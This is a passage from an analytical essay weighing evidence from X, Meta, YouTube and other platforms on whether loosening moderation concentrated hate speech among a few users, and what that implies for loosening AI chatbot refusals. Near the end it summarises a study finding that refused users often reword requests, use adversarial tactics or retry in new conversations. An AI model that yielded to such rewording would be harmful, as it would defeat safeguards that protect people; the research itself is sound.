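Loosening enforcement can only leave up posts that a platform would otherwise have taken down, and Twitter took down little. Tonneau and colleagues had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from 21 September 2022, then checked five months later which were still online. By then, 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone, though users may have deleted some of them themselves. Suspensions, which were certainly Twitter's decision, accounted for 8.6%.

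Twitter also didn't seem to single out hate. Hateful tweets were only 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points more likely to disappear than comparable harmless ones, depending on what else the researchers controlled for. The gap was 29 points for scams and 17 for adult content. Tweets that called for violence were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets. If Twitter had consistently made them less visible, they should also have attracted less early engagement than comparable content, but they didn't. Hateful tweets are rare, though, so these last tests could have missed modest differences.

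Other estimates are lower still. An earlier study found that Twitter removed 3.6% of hateful English-language tweets within a month of their posting in 2020, and leaked documents suggest that Facebook removed about 5% of hateful content in 2021.

The five months extend into Musk's ownership, so some of the weak enforcement could be due to him. Tonneau and colleagues attribute most of it to the previous management. The previous moderation team was still in place for roughly the first month, and even then Twitter did not promptly remove the most obvious violent hate. Excluding accounts that Musk reinstated did not change the results.

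At these rates, posts that moderators stopped deleting can explain only part of the 50% rise. If Twitter had kept every hateful tweet that disappeared, about 26% more hateful tweets would have stayed online. If it had kept only those that disappeared through suspensions, the increase would have been about 11%. Most of the rise therefore probably came from people posting more hate. Looser moderation could still have caused that by letting suspended users return or by making others less afraid of punishment.

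If an AI model declines most harmful requests, loosening its refusals could allow far more harmful material than Twitter's removals had ever prevented. The size of the effect on X is therefore a poor guide to what would happen with a chatbot.

Low removal rates before the purchase also make later tests of X harder to interpret. In June 2023, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns against online abuse, reported hateful posts by 100 users and found that X had not acted on 99% of them four days later. In September it reported 300 more, and 86% were still up after a week. These results show that reporting a post rarely got it removed, but not whether reporting had worked better before the purchase.

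### What changed at Meta in 2025

In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also relaxed its moderation. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) explains that the company's automated systems would focus on illegal and highly harmful content, and that it would rely more on users to report less severe violations. Meta switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes, and it required more certainty before removing a post.

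Meta also changed its written rules, whereas X had left its definition of hateful content largely unchanged. Benjamin Good, a policy director at Meta, told an Australian royal commission on antisemitism in July 2026 that the company had made small changes so that people could say things "they were saying in Congress, on the news", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

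Unlike X, Meta regularly publishes what it calls prevalence, the estimated percentage of all content views that went to content breaking its rules. In the first quarter of 2025, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and that of violent and graphic content from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Most other categories stayed about the same. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reported that a Meta spokesman later said the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025". Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers the first half of 2026, doesn't list hateful conduct among the categories that changed.

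Meta's measure of hate speech prevalence depends on its rules. If Meta now permits a remark that it banned in 2024, the remark no longer counts, however many people see it. Stable prevalence could therefore hide an increase in what the old rules treated as hate. This weakens what would otherwise be the best evidence that a large platform can loosen its moderation without exposing people to more hate. An independent researcher could check by applying the 2024 rules to samples of posts from before and after the change.

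Facebook acted on 5.8 million hateful items in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, a drop of 79%. The commissioner asked Good for a plausible explanation. Good said he didn't know and didn't want to speculate, but that the old approach was more prone to removing posts by mistake. Meta had estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. If that rate held for hate, eliminating every mistake would have cut removals by only 10% to 20%, and most of the drop would need another cause, such as narrower rules, less hate on Facebook or violations that nobody reported.

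By the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook was about three times its level before the policy change. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), it rose to 0.19–0.20%, fell to 0.15–0.16% at the end of 2025, and then rose to 0.20–0.21%. Meta attributed the first increase partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes, which is close to saying that looser enforcement contributed. It attributed the latest increase to real-world events. Meta had planned to start using AI tools to measure prevalence in 2026, so the newest figures may not be fully comparable with the older ones.

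### What independent studies of Meta measured

None of the independent studies estimates how common hate speech is across Facebook or Instagram. Two counted abuse aimed at American politicians, who may attract much more of it than most users.

The Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, collected 337,763 comments from the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress between 1 January and 7 April 2025. Its *Nearly Five-Fold Increase in Antisemitic Harassment on Facebook* (2025) reports that these pages received 6.5 antisemitic comments a day until 4 February and almost 30 a day afterwards. But total comments rose eightfold on the same date, so the antisemitic share did not rise and may well have fallen.

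ADL described the shares of antisemitic and toxic comments as relatively consistent, and took this as a sign that Meta was reducing all of its moderation. Reduced moderation seems unlikely to explain the whole jump in comments, because most comments presumably broke no rules under either policy. A surge of interest in Congress during the first weeks of a new administration is at least as plausible an explanation. Whatever the cause, the members of Congress received several times as much antisemitic abuse as before.

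The second, larger study, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, analysed nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at members of Congress from both parties. According to Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, threats of violence rose from 1,800 to 7,600 after the change, hateful comments from 6,900 to more than 30,000, and bullying and harassment from 15,700 to 39,900. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, summarised this as a quadrupling of hateful comments on Facebook, but the study covered only comments directed at members of Congress.

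ADL's figures show why raw counts like these should be compared with the total number of comments. If members of Congress received four times as many comments of every kind, hate would rise fourfold but its share would stay the same. The CCDH figures suggest that threats and hate rose about fourfold, while bullying rose about two and a half times. More comments overall would not by itself produce that difference, but looser enforcement or angrier politics might.

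ADL also tested Instagram's response to user reports, which matter more now that Meta relies on them. In results published in April 2026, ADL found that Instagram had failed to remove 93% of the hateful and extremist content its researchers reported. Like the CCDH tests of X, this test measured enforcement and doesn't show how much hate speech there was.

The campaign groups UltraViolet, All Out and GLAAD surveyed about 7,000 active users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads who belong to groups that Meta's rules protect. Most said they felt less safe since the January changes, according to 404 Media's *Meta Users Feel Less Safe Since It Weakened ‘Hateful Conduct’ Policy*. GLAAD also wrote that harmful content had surged. The survey can't establish a surge, because people might feel less safe after seeing more hate, seeing worse hate, or reading that Meta had decided to allow it.

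## Whether influential accounts took a larger share of the hate

The rise in hate speech on X could have come from many people or from a few. The view that influential accounts were responsible rests mainly on two studies of the weeks around Musk's purchase. One mapped who retweeted hateful tweets and identified the accounts whose position in the network changed most. The other compared how much attention far-right accounts and other accounts received. Neither calculated the top accounts' share of the hate before and after the purchase.

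### How researchers picked out 57 key accounts

Arun, Chhatani and colleagues (2024), in *X-posing Free Speech*, studied the month before the purchase and the month after it, from 27 September to 28 November 2022. They chose 32 keywords from Wikipedia's list of ethnic slurs, based on how severe the terms were and how often people used them on Twitter. They collected every English-language tweet, excluding retweets, that contained at least one keyword. The result was about a million tweets from 584,416 users.

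Tweets that contain a slur aren't always hateful, so the researchers ran them through HateXplain, a program that scores text from 0 (normal) to 1 (abusive). They kept the 288,566 tweets that scored above 0.5, which came from 202,884 users. They then selected the 6,168 users who had posted at least three hateful tweets.

Arun and colleagues then mapped who retweeted whom. The 6,168 users had posted 7,385 hateful tweets that somebody retweeted, and each retweet became a link between two accounts. The network gained 1,793 links a day before the purchase and 4,814 a day after it, an increase of 168%. The number of separate clusters grew by 97 a day after the purchase, down from 117. The researchers took this slower growth as a hint that "bridge" users were connecting communities that had been separate. But extra links tend to join clusters no matter who makes them, so the slower growth is weak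 evidence that particular users were responsible.

To find the most important accounts, the researchers used PageRank, which the founders of Google devised to rank web pages by the links between them. Applied to retweets, it treats each one as a vote. A vote from a high-scoring account counts for more, and an account that retweets many others splits its vote among them:

PR(x) = (1 − d) / N + d × Σ PR(y) / L(y)

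The sum covers every account y that retweeted x. L(y) is the number of accounts that y retweeted, N is the number of accounts in the network, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. Every account starts with the same score, and a computer repeats the calculation until the scores settle. An account with one retweet from a very prominent account can therefore outrank an account with ten retweets from obscure ones.

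Arun and colleagues recalculated the scores for each day and ranked accounts by three measures of change:

- the sum of an account's daily changes over the whole period
- its largest change in one day
- the difference between its highest score before the purchase and its highest score after it

The researchers took the top 1,000 accounts on each of three measures and kept those that appeared on all three lists. They also checked the results by hand to remove accounts that qualified only because they were popular or because of the choice of keywords. They identified 57 key accounts this way. Most seemed to be right-wing, and "MAGA" was the most distinctive term in the top accounts' profiles, though "Biden" and "Prochoice" also appeared.

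### Why the 57 accounts don't show that hate became concentrated

All three measures count a fall in score the same way as a rise. An account that fell from 0.020 to 0.005 changed as much as one that rose from 0.005 to 0.020, so the 57 may include accounts that lost influence after the purchase. Some losses were also inevitable, because PageRank scores add up to 1 across the network and this network grew every day, leaving a smaller share of the total for the accounts that were there first.

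The method would also find accounts whose scores changed in any two months. To link the changes to the purchase, the researchers would have needed to run it on an earlier period and compare the results. Even then, a list of accounts whose scores changed a lot does not measure how much hate they posted or how many people saw it.

It is also unclear whether the 57 were influential in the ordinary sense. The basic network didn't record which of two linked accounts had retweeted the other, so PageRank ranks highly both people who retweet many others and people whom many others retweet. Arun and colleagues also tried a network that recorded direction, but they don't say which version produced the final list. Among the 2,000 top-ranked users, accounts with more followers tended to rank higher, but only moderately so (absolute correlation 0.43). The researchers' best statistical model, which used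 profile details and earlier tweets, explained about a quarter of the variation in rank.

The paper nevertheless describes a "few key individuals contributing disproportionately to the surge" and suggests that platforms could delay loosening the rules for them. Such a delay would be useful if those people had caused much of the rise, but Arun and colleagues don't report how many hateful tweets the 57 accounts posted, or how many retweets they received, before or after the purchase.

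The growth in links doesn't show whether influential accounts took a larger share of the hate, because it would look the same if every account's retweets had grown in proportion. The network also covers only 8.5% of the 87,027 hateful tweets that other people retweeted.

The higher figure may cover only the first nine days after the purchase. At 1,793 links a day for the 31 days before the purchase and 4,814 a day for the 31 days after it, the network would have about 205,000 links, but it has 99,428. The researchers divided the network into 40 daily steps. Counting 31 days before the purchase and nine after it would give about 98,900 links, close to the actual total. If so, the increase describes only a period when the use of hate terms briefly spiked.

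### Most hateful posters posted once or twice

The same data contain better evidence about whether a few users posted most of the hateful tweets, but it suggests they did not. The 202,884 users who posted hateful tweets averaged 1.4 each over two months, and only 3% posted three or more. The other 196,716 posted at least one each, so together they produced at least 68% of the hateful tweets. The most active 3% produced between 6% and 32%.

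These limits are rough. The program probably mislabelled some harmless tweets, which would add people who posted no hate. Someone who posted hate every day but used one of the 32 slurs only once would look like an occasional poster. The figures also combine the two months, so the most active users' share may have risen or fallen between them. Even so, a few heavy users clearly didn't write most of these tweets.

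It is also uncertain how much the total rose. Arun and colleagues report that tweets containing the keywords increased by 32.8%, but that the average number of hateful tweets rose by only 8.6%, from 15,337 to 16,658 a day. These daily averages match the million tweets that contained a keyword, not the 288,566 hateful tweets, which come to about 4,600 a day. The paper therefore gives two different increases for what seems to be the same set of tweets. The 32.8% may be an average of the changes for individual slurs, which would give a rare slur as much weight as a common one.

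There is some evidence that people who already posted hate posted more of it after the purchase. The proportion of the 6,168 users' original tweets that contained hate rose by 32.6% in relative terms. *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023), an earlier paper by Hickey and colleagues, also found an increase among a sample of hateful users followed for a month on either side of the purchase. Both results concern the intensity of these users' hate, and neither shows whether their share of all hate rose.

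### Far-right accounts gained more attention than others

Barrie (2023), in *Did the Musk takeover boost contentious actors on Twitter?*, has the clearest comparison of different kinds of accounts. From 9 to 11 November 2022, Twitter let anyone buy the blue tick, which had previously marked verified accounts. Two software developers published a list of about 138,000 buyers, and Barrie matched it with an existing list of accounts active in far-right networks. From the accounts on both lists, Barrie took the 1,000 with the highest PageRank in those networks and obtained tweets from 961 of them. The comparison group was 943 buyers who were not on the far-right list.

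After the purchase, retweets of the far-right accounts rose by about 70% and likes by 14%. For the general accounts, retweets rose by 28% and likes by 4%. These estimates compare each account with its own average since May 2022 and adjust for how many tweets it posted that day. A further test in the *Appendix for “Did the Musk takeover boost contentious actors on Twitter?”* (2023) puts both groups in one model and gives similar increases in retweets, about 66% and 24%. The difference between the groups is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

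These are gains in reach. Because Barrie adjusted for the number of tweets, the gains don't show whether the accounts posted more. The far-right accounts were already heavy users, though, and averaged about 26 tweets a day each, compared with 7 for the general accounts.

When one group's retweets grow faster than everyone else's, its share of the total rises, though perhaps by less than one might expect from a 70% increase. Suppose far-right accounts receive 10% of all retweets. If their retweets grow by 70% and everyone else's by 28%, their share rises to about 13%. The averages also don't show whether the ten most prominent accounts gained more than the other 951.

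Barrie didn't measure how hateful the tweets were. The accounts were active in far-right networks, but their retweeted posts could have been about other subjects, such as inflation. Everyone in the sample had also paid for a blue tick within three days of its launch, and people willing to do that may have had more enthusiastic followers than most. The study had no left-wing group for comparison, and Barrie notes that engagement may have increased for political accounts of all kinds.

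Barrie favours the explanation that people who sympathised with these accounts became more active. To test it, Barrie sampled 10,000 users who had retweeted the far-right accounts. These users leaned heavily to the right and became more active around the purchase, starting before it was complete. Musk's promises could have encouraged them by then, but he had not yet changed moderation. Under this explanation, participation and concentration could also rise together, because many newly active people could retweet the same few accounts.

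The other explanation is that Twitter changed how it ranked tweets and showed some accounts to more people. Barrie couldn't separate this from an increase in sympathisers. The accounts got no clear extra boost after buying the blue tick, so the tick itself seems not to have helped, at least at first.

### Influential accounts were not always more hostile

A larger German dataset shows why influential accounts should be compared with everyone else. In *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, Pournaki and Olbrich (2026) used a language model to classify over 17 million tweets from April 2021 to July 2023. They counted a tweet as antagonizing if it portrayed someone as an enemy or attacked them with contempt, a much broader category than hate speech. In trending topics, 28% of tweets were antagonizing from October 2021 to July 2022, and 37% were in the same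 months a year later.

The 1,000 most retweeted users were no more hostile than their political camps as a whole. On the right, 44% of these influencers' tweets were antagonizing, compared with 49% for the whole camp. On the left, the figures were 22% and 28%. These differences are small enough to be due to measurement error.

Influencers got more attention when they were hostile than when they were neutral. The most active retweeters shared antagonizing tweets from their own side's influencers about twice as often as neutral ones. They shared ordinary criticism slightly more often still, so hostility had no advantage over criticism. Pournaki and Olbrich give these figures for the whole period, so we can't tell from them whether influencers gained a larger share of the attention after Musk's purchase.

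Hateful users were prominent on other platforms too. *Hatemongers ride on echo chambers to escalate hate speech diffusion* (2023) examined cascades, the chains of reposts that spread from one original post. Users who posted a lot of hate started 56% of the cascades of more than 50 posts on Twitter and 88% of those on Gab, a social network with very little moderation. But Gab also attracted different people, many of them from the far right, and most cascades that hateful users started on either platform came from posts that weren't hateful. The difference therefore isn't clear evidence that looser rules give hateful users more reach.

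### What happened when suspended accounts returned

Musk's amnesty for suspended accounts is the most obvious way looser enforcement could have increased a few accounts' share of the hate. He announced it on 24 November 2022 and planned to start it the following week, according to the Associated Press's *Musk says granting 'amnesty' to suspended Twitter accounts* (2022). Arun and colleagues' data end on 28 November and Barrie's at about the same time, so neither study could measure what happened when most of the suspended accounts returned.

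*Where Are They Now?*, a student research poster by Custer, Boxley and Rose, randomly sampled 5,260 accounts from a list of 52,603 that Twitter had reinstated by March 2023. Only 51.5% had posted or shared anything since their return. The active accounts often discussed right-wing American politics, and some posts were racist or sexist. The poster gives no figure for hateful posts per account. The list may also over-represent some groups of connected users, because its compiler found accounts through the friend and follower lists of selected users.

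There is little reason to expect that suspension had reformed the users who came back. *I'll be back* (2021) studied accounts that Twitter suspended and later restored before Musk owned it. After they returned, their tweets contained about as much disgust as before the suspension and were about as positive or negative overall. If the same was true of the users restored by the amnesty, they would have added to the hate roughly in proportion to how much they had posted before.

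Those users were probably not the most influential. Tonneau and colleagues checked 902 users with a hateful tweet in their September 2022 sample and found that Twitter had suspended 85 of them within five months. The suspended users had a median of 143 followers and had posted 48 other tweets on the day of the study. The other 817 had a median of 275 followers and 18 other tweets. In the wider sample, which included people who posted scams, adult content and harmless tweets, Twitter was also much less likely to suspend verified accounts.

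Most of the suspended accounts seem to have belonged to people who posted a lot to small audiences. If X had only stopped suspending people, heavy users' share of the volume might have risen while influential accounts' share of the reach hardly changed. The amnesty could still have affected reach because it also brought back a few people with millions of followers. But the sample is small, at 85 accounts, and some of the suspensions happened after the purchase.

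Loosening a rule doesn't always bring back what it prohibited. In June 2023, YouTube stopped removing videos that denied the result of the 2020 US presidential election. Pisharody, Norton and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in YouTube's Content Moderation Policy Had Little Detectable Impact*, found no short-term increase in the supply of this material or the demand for it. They used three statistical methods and data from YouTube, Facebook, Google and conspiracy groups on Telegram. They attribute the result to YouTube having already marginalized such videos. The study concerns false claims rather than hate, but it makes it unsafe to assume that prominent accounts will post more prohibited material whenever moderation is loosened.

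### What X's ranking algorithm favoured

A ranking algorithm chooses which posts each user sees and in what order, so it can make a few accounts more visible even if nobody changes what they write. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) measured this with the feeds of 806 Americans in February 2023. The data included what each person saw in the algorithmic feed and what they would have seen at the same moment in a chronological one. The main comparison used 376 of these people, half left-leaning and half right-leaning.

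The algorithm concentrated attention, mostly on Musk. The researchers used a centralization score that is 0 when every account reaches the same number of people and approaches 1 when a single account dominates. The score was 0.24 in the chronological feeds and 0.46 in the algorithmic ones. Musk's account reached 94 of the 376 participants in the chronological feeds and 179 in the algorithmic ones. The next most visible account, President Biden's, reached slightly fewer people in the algorithmic feeds, 68 instead of 74.

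Among accounts other than Musk's, the algorithm reduced the visibility of news organizations such as the Associated Press and The New York Times and increased that of political provocateurs. Accounts did better if Musk had replied to or retweeted them, or if more of their tweets stirred up conflict. An account's number of followers made no detectable difference once the researchers controlled for these and other features.

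Both feeds come from the same weeks in 2023, so comparing them shows what the algorithm did under Musk but not what he had changed. Efstratiou and colleagues note that an earlier study by Twitter staff and academics had already found that the platform's ranking favored right-leaning politicians and news sources. Efstratiou and colleagues also measured how much tweets stirred up conflict, which a tweet can do without being hateful.

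X's published code shows some changes that could have favoured certain accounts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that the 2023 version multiplied the ranking scores of authors with a paid blue tick by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. By 2025 these boosts had been removed or no longer ran. The ranking model still uses whether an author has a tick, along with a reputation score based on PageRank, but the published code doesn't show how much either counts.

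Efstratiou and colleagues found no advantage for paid ticks in February 2023, a month before X first released the code, although a fourfold boost should be easy to see in people's feeds. The boosts may have started later, or the settings in use may have differed from the published ones. Evidence on the older kind of verification is also mixed. *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* (2023) found that the algorithm amplified unreliable tweets about COVID-19 and climate change far more when verified users posted them. In Efstratiou and colleagues' data, verified businesses and government accounts lost visibility. Anyone with a subscription could get a paid tick, so a boost for it could help an unknown account as much as a famous one.

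By late 2024, X's recommendations were moderately concentrated. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, set up 120 artificial accounts and collected over 9 million tweets from their feeds around the US presidential election. The average Gini coefficient for exposure was above 0.45 among accounts that X recommended but the artificial accounts didn't follow. Earlier research had found about 0.6 to 0.7 for tweets from accounts that people did follow. The two measures cover different parts of the feed, so comparing them can't show whether exposure became more concentrated under Musk.

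### The version of the premise that survives

The evidence supports the narrower claim that accounts at the centre of far-right networks gained attention faster than other accounts after Musk bought Twitter. Some of this attention plausibly went to hateful posts, so these accounts' share of the views of hate may have grown. But nobody has measured that share before and after the purchase, and new sympathisers or a different ranking algorithm could have increased it even if the rules on hate had stayed the same.

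The argument about AI models depends on the claim that looser rules made a few heavy users responsible for a larger share of the hateful posts. No study has shown this, and most of the hateful tweets that Arun and colleagues collected came from people who posted one or two each. The gains that researchers did find depended on retweets and recommendations, which a private chatbot conversation doesn't have.

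Arun and colleagues offer their dataset on request, so other researchers should still be able to test the claim about volume for the first month. They could do this by calculating the top 1%'s share of the hateful tweets separately for each month.

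## How refusals affect who produces harmful output

The argument's second premise is that loosening a model's refusals resembles loosening moderation in the respects that concentrated hate among a few users. Nobody has shown that looser moderation did concentrate hate. Even if it did, most of the plausible causes require an audience, which a private chatbot doesn't have. Uneven demand for harmful material doesn't require one, but it could raise or lower the heaviest users' share of harmful output when refusals are loosened, depending on how different people respond to being refused.

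### Causes that need an audience

A post on X can reach millions of people through followers, reposts and the ranking algorithm, with no further effort from its author. Except when Grok posts in public, a chatbot's answer reaches only the user until they share it on another service, whose moderation then affects how far it spreads.

X's ranked feed seems to favour hostile posts as well as certain accounts. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from the US election of November 2024. An AI model with a fixed persona controlled each account and chose which posts to like and whom to follow. The accounts' ranked feeds contained more toxic and polarizing posts than their chronological ones, though the ranked feed also differs by including posts from accounts the user doesn't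 follow. Ranking also affects how much people use X. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to one feed or the other for seven weeks in 2023, and found that moving from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased engagement.

The social approval theory holds that people post hate to win praise from like-minded users, so more likes should lead to more hate. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (Markowitz and Taylor, 2025) tested this prediction on 110 million messages posted from 2018 to 2021 on Parler, a lightly moderated network popular with American conservatives. When a hateful post got more upvotes than that user's hateful posts usually did, the user's next post was slightly less likely to contain hate, with the odds falling by about 4% for each standard deviation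 in upvotes. However, users posted a larger proportion of hate in the week after receiving more upvotes, and there was no clear relationship over a month or longer.

Earlier studies that Markowitz and Taylor review also conflict. One found no link between likes and later toxicity on Gab, while another found that likes and supportive replies on X preceded more hate. Approval may therefore cause heavy posting, but the evidence is weak.

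An audience can also discourage people. In *Spiral of Silence*, Bao and Liu (2025) model users who decide whether to post by weighing their motivation against the reactions they expect from allies and opponents. Someone alone with a chatbot expects neither praise nor attacks. A person who would never post a slur under their own name might ask for one in private, while a committed poster who enjoys applause has less reason to produce more. Both effects would make harmful output less concentrated in private chats than on a social media platform. Bao and Liu's model can't show how much a keen user would produce, because each user in it creates at most one item.

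### What each rule acts on, and what an item costs

Social media moderators remove a post after someone has published it, perhaps after thousands of people have seen it, whereas a model refuses before the harmful material exists. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes refusals as gatekeepers. Moderators can also rely on viewers to report what they missed, but in a private chat only the person who asked for the material sees it.

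Suspension threatens influential accounts more than others, because someone with two million followers could lose an audience that took years to build, while someone with 40 has little to lose. If users respond to this risk, a platform that suspends fewer people should embolden its influential accounts the most. Looser moderation could plausibly concentrate hate on X among those accounts in this way, but a private chat has no close equivalent. A user loses about as much from a chatbot's refusal whatever their following. A chatbot ban can take away saved conversations or paid access, but these losses don't grow with follower count either.

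Loosening refusals can also reduce the effort of making harmful content much more than loosening moderation can. Writing a hateful post takes seconds under any rules, and reposting one takes a tap. A convincing fake photograph used to take skill and time, but an image model that doesn't refuse can make one from a short description. For someone without editing skills, the refusal may be the main obstacle.

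The developer pays for the computing behind each output, so it has a reason to limit free use and charge for more. A daily cap on free use restricts the heaviest users and hardly affects someone who wants one picture. A flat monthly fee discourages that person, but lets a heavy user who has paid it make more pictures at no extra charge, up to any cap. The same loosening of refusals could therefore concentrate misuse among a few subscribers while spreading it across many free users.

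### An experiment that replaced a personalized feed with a random one

We could learn little about private chatbots from social media if feeds caused most toxic sharing, but more if people mainly sought out toxic material. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) tested this on TipTop, a pseudonym for an Indian platform similar to TikTok. In February 2023, TipTop replaced the personalized feeds of about 2 million randomly chosen users, or 1% of its total, with randomly drawn posts. Another 6 million users kept their usual feeds as a control group. None of these users knew about the experiment.

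Kalra analysed 231,814 of these users, who all used the platform in Hindi and had viewed at least 200 posts in December 2022. A post counted as toxic if Perspective scored it above 0.2. The Reddit and Twitter studies used much higher cut-offs, but 0.2 best matched the judgments of Hindi-speaking students. The table compares users with random feeds to the control group over the first month.

| Measure | Difference with a random feed |
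|---|---|
| Toxic posts viewed | −27% (about 14 instead of 19) |
| Toxic posts shared | −20% |
| Toxic posts shared per toxic post viewed | +18% |
| All posts viewed | −14% |
| Time spent on the platform | −35% |

Users shared fewer toxic posts without the personalized feed, so the feed clearly caused some of the toxic sharing. But they shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they still saw, so sharing fell less than viewing. Kalra concludes that users' existing tastes matter more than what the feed shows them. In a later survey, political attitudes were about the same among users with and without the personalized feed.

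Kalra estimates that a 1% cut in exposure to toxic posts reduces toxic sharing by only 0.16%. In the raw figures, the reduction is about 0.74% for each 1%, but this is partly because people used the platform less. The lower estimate comes from an economic model and depends on the assumption that the algorithm had already matched the proportion of toxic posts in each feed to that user's taste. If the match was imperfect, the estimate could be wrong, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment itself.

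The random feed affected users differently depending on how much toxic material they had seen before. In the control group, the fifth of users with the most toxic feeds viewed an average of 38 toxic posts in the month. Similar users with random feeds viewed 49% fewer and shared 34% fewer. With random feeds, the fifth who had seen the least toxic material viewed about 13 toxic posts instead of ten, but they didn't share more.

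These figures imply that the fifth of users most interested in toxic posts accounted for about 40% of toxic views with personalized feeds and 28% with random ones. Their share of toxic sharing was also about a sixth lower with random feeds. So personalization concentrated both the viewing and the sharing of toxic posts among these users.

A random feed makes toxic posts harder to find, much as refusals make harmful outputs harder to get. On TipTop, the random feed held back the keenest users most, which supports the prediction that removing refusals would increase their share of harmful output. However, a personalized feed shows toxic posts to people who want them and keeps those posts away from everyone else, while looser refusals make harmful output easier for everyone to get, including people who are only curious. Most TipTop users also create no posts, so the experiment is about passing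 on other people's material.

Some of the keenest users also spent less time on TipTop. The top fifth viewed 23% fewer posts overall and reported in the survey that they spent more time on other platforms. The Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 talk notice, *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour*, attributes the overall drop in toxic exposure mainly to reduced use by people interested in toxic posts. The 2025 figures don't fully support this. The top fifth's toxic views fell by 49%, and lower use alone would have reduced them by only about 23%, so the change in what the feed showed them must have mattered too.

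### A model of participation and intensity

The model below is the author's illustration, and all its numbers are invented. In it, a refusal deters a user through the time spent trying again, the chance of never getting the output, and any risk of losing the account. The user goes ahead if the value of the output to them outweighs these deterrents combined.

Loosening refusals lowers the cost, which has two effects. Some people who previously thought even one harmful output wasn't worth the trouble now get one, so participation rises. People who were already getting harmful outputs find that more of them are worth the trouble, so intensity rises. If there are D determined users with d outputs each and C casual users with one output each, the determined users' share is:

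share = (D × d) / (D × d + C)

Suppose that under strict rules, 100 determined users get ten harmful outputs each and 500 casual users get one each. The table compares this with two possible results of loosening the rules. In both, there are still 100 determined users, and each casual user still gets one output.

| Rules and response | Outputs per determined user | Casual users | Total outputs | Determined users' share |
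|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 500 | 1,500 | 67% |
| Looser, with many new casual users | 20 | 5,000 | 7,000 | 29% |
| Looser, with much heavier use | 60 | 1,000 | 7,000 | 86% |

The determined users' share of harmful output rises only if their output grows by a larger factor than the casual users'. When many newcomers arrive, the determined users' output doubles and the casual users' grows tenfold, so the determined users' share falls from 67% to 29%. With much heavier use, the determined users' output grows sixfold and the casual users' doubles, so the share rises from 67% to 86%. Total output is 7,000 in both cases.

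If the developer could also ban all 100 determined users before they produced anything, 5,000 harmful outputs would remain in the case with many newcomers, over three times the 1,500 produced under strict refusals without bans. Only 1,000 would remain in the case where determined users use the model much more heavily. Real bans would prevent less misuse, because a developer has to see some misuse before it can identify a heavy user.

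A cap on outputs per user, which is separate from refusals, could also change the measured concentration. In the case of much heavier use, a cap of 20 would reduce the determined users' outputs from 6,000 to 2,000. The total would fall to 3,000 and their share to 67%, the same as under strict rules.

How loosening refusals affects concentration depends partly on whether they delay a user once or with every output. Suppose someone needs an hour to find a service that will do what they want, and has no trouble after that. That is one minute per output for a person who wants 60 outputs, but an hour for a person who wants one. Such refusals mainly stop casual users, so removing them would spread misuse across more people. But if every output takes an extra ten minutes, the person who wants 60 has to spend an extra ten hours. Refusals then limit how much determined users produce, and removing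 them could concentrate misuse among those users.

The effect of looser refusals on heavy use also depends on the kind of harm. Someone who wants dangerous instructions may need only one good answer, so looser refusals can't raise that person's output much. Someone harassing a former partner might want a new image every day. Loosening refusals on sexualized images could therefore lead to far heavier use than loosening them on technical information. Counts of outputs wouldn't show that one dangerous answer can do more damage than many images.

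The model also assumes that casual users stay casual. Some may return after their first request succeeds and eventually become heavy users. Misuse would then look spread across many users in the first week after refusals are loosened and more concentrated several months later.

### How people react when a chatbot refuses

Counts of harmful outputs per user before and after a change in refusals could replace the invented numbers if they separate people who had already produced harmful output from people who hadn't. Ideally, a developer would loosen refusals for randomly chosen users and compare them with everyone else. Kireyev (2026) points out in *RAW* that the developer would then have to deliberately answer risky requests it would normally refuse, which is hard to justify ethically.

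Kireyev instead used the inconsistency of chatbots, which may refuse a request in one conversation and answer an almost identical one in another, partly by chance. Using two public collections of real conversations from 2023 to 2025, Kireyev compared what users did after a refusal with what they did after an answer, adjusting for what they had asked and how risky it was. The study covered 15 models, some in two different samples of conversations, for a total of 19 samples. Thirteen of these had enough data for a precise estimate.

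In seven of those 13 samples, a refusal reduced the chance that the user sent another message in the same conversation by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Even the smallest of the seven reductions, in a sample of risky requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o, was large relative to the starting rate, as the chance fell from about 10% to 7%. In relative terms, Kireyev's figures imply that refusals cut the chance of another message by 24% to 51% across the seven samples.

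The 13 samples contain about 22,000 conversations that began with a refusal, and the user sent another message in only 3,046 of them, or 14%. A language model classified these next messages, excluding empty ones. In that classification, 58% repeated or reworded the refused request, and another 20% used more adversarial tactics. People therefore visibly persisted within the same conversation only about a tenth of the time.

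Not all of the other 86% gave up. Many conversations end after one reply even when the model answers, and users can start a new conversation, which Kireyev's measure doesn't count as continuing. In the three largest samples of risky requests, Kireyev paired refused requests with very similar ones that the model had answered. Between 77% and 84% of the pairs came from the same internet address. So people often made nearly the same request in more than one conversation, and a study that looked only within single conversations would miss much of this persistence.

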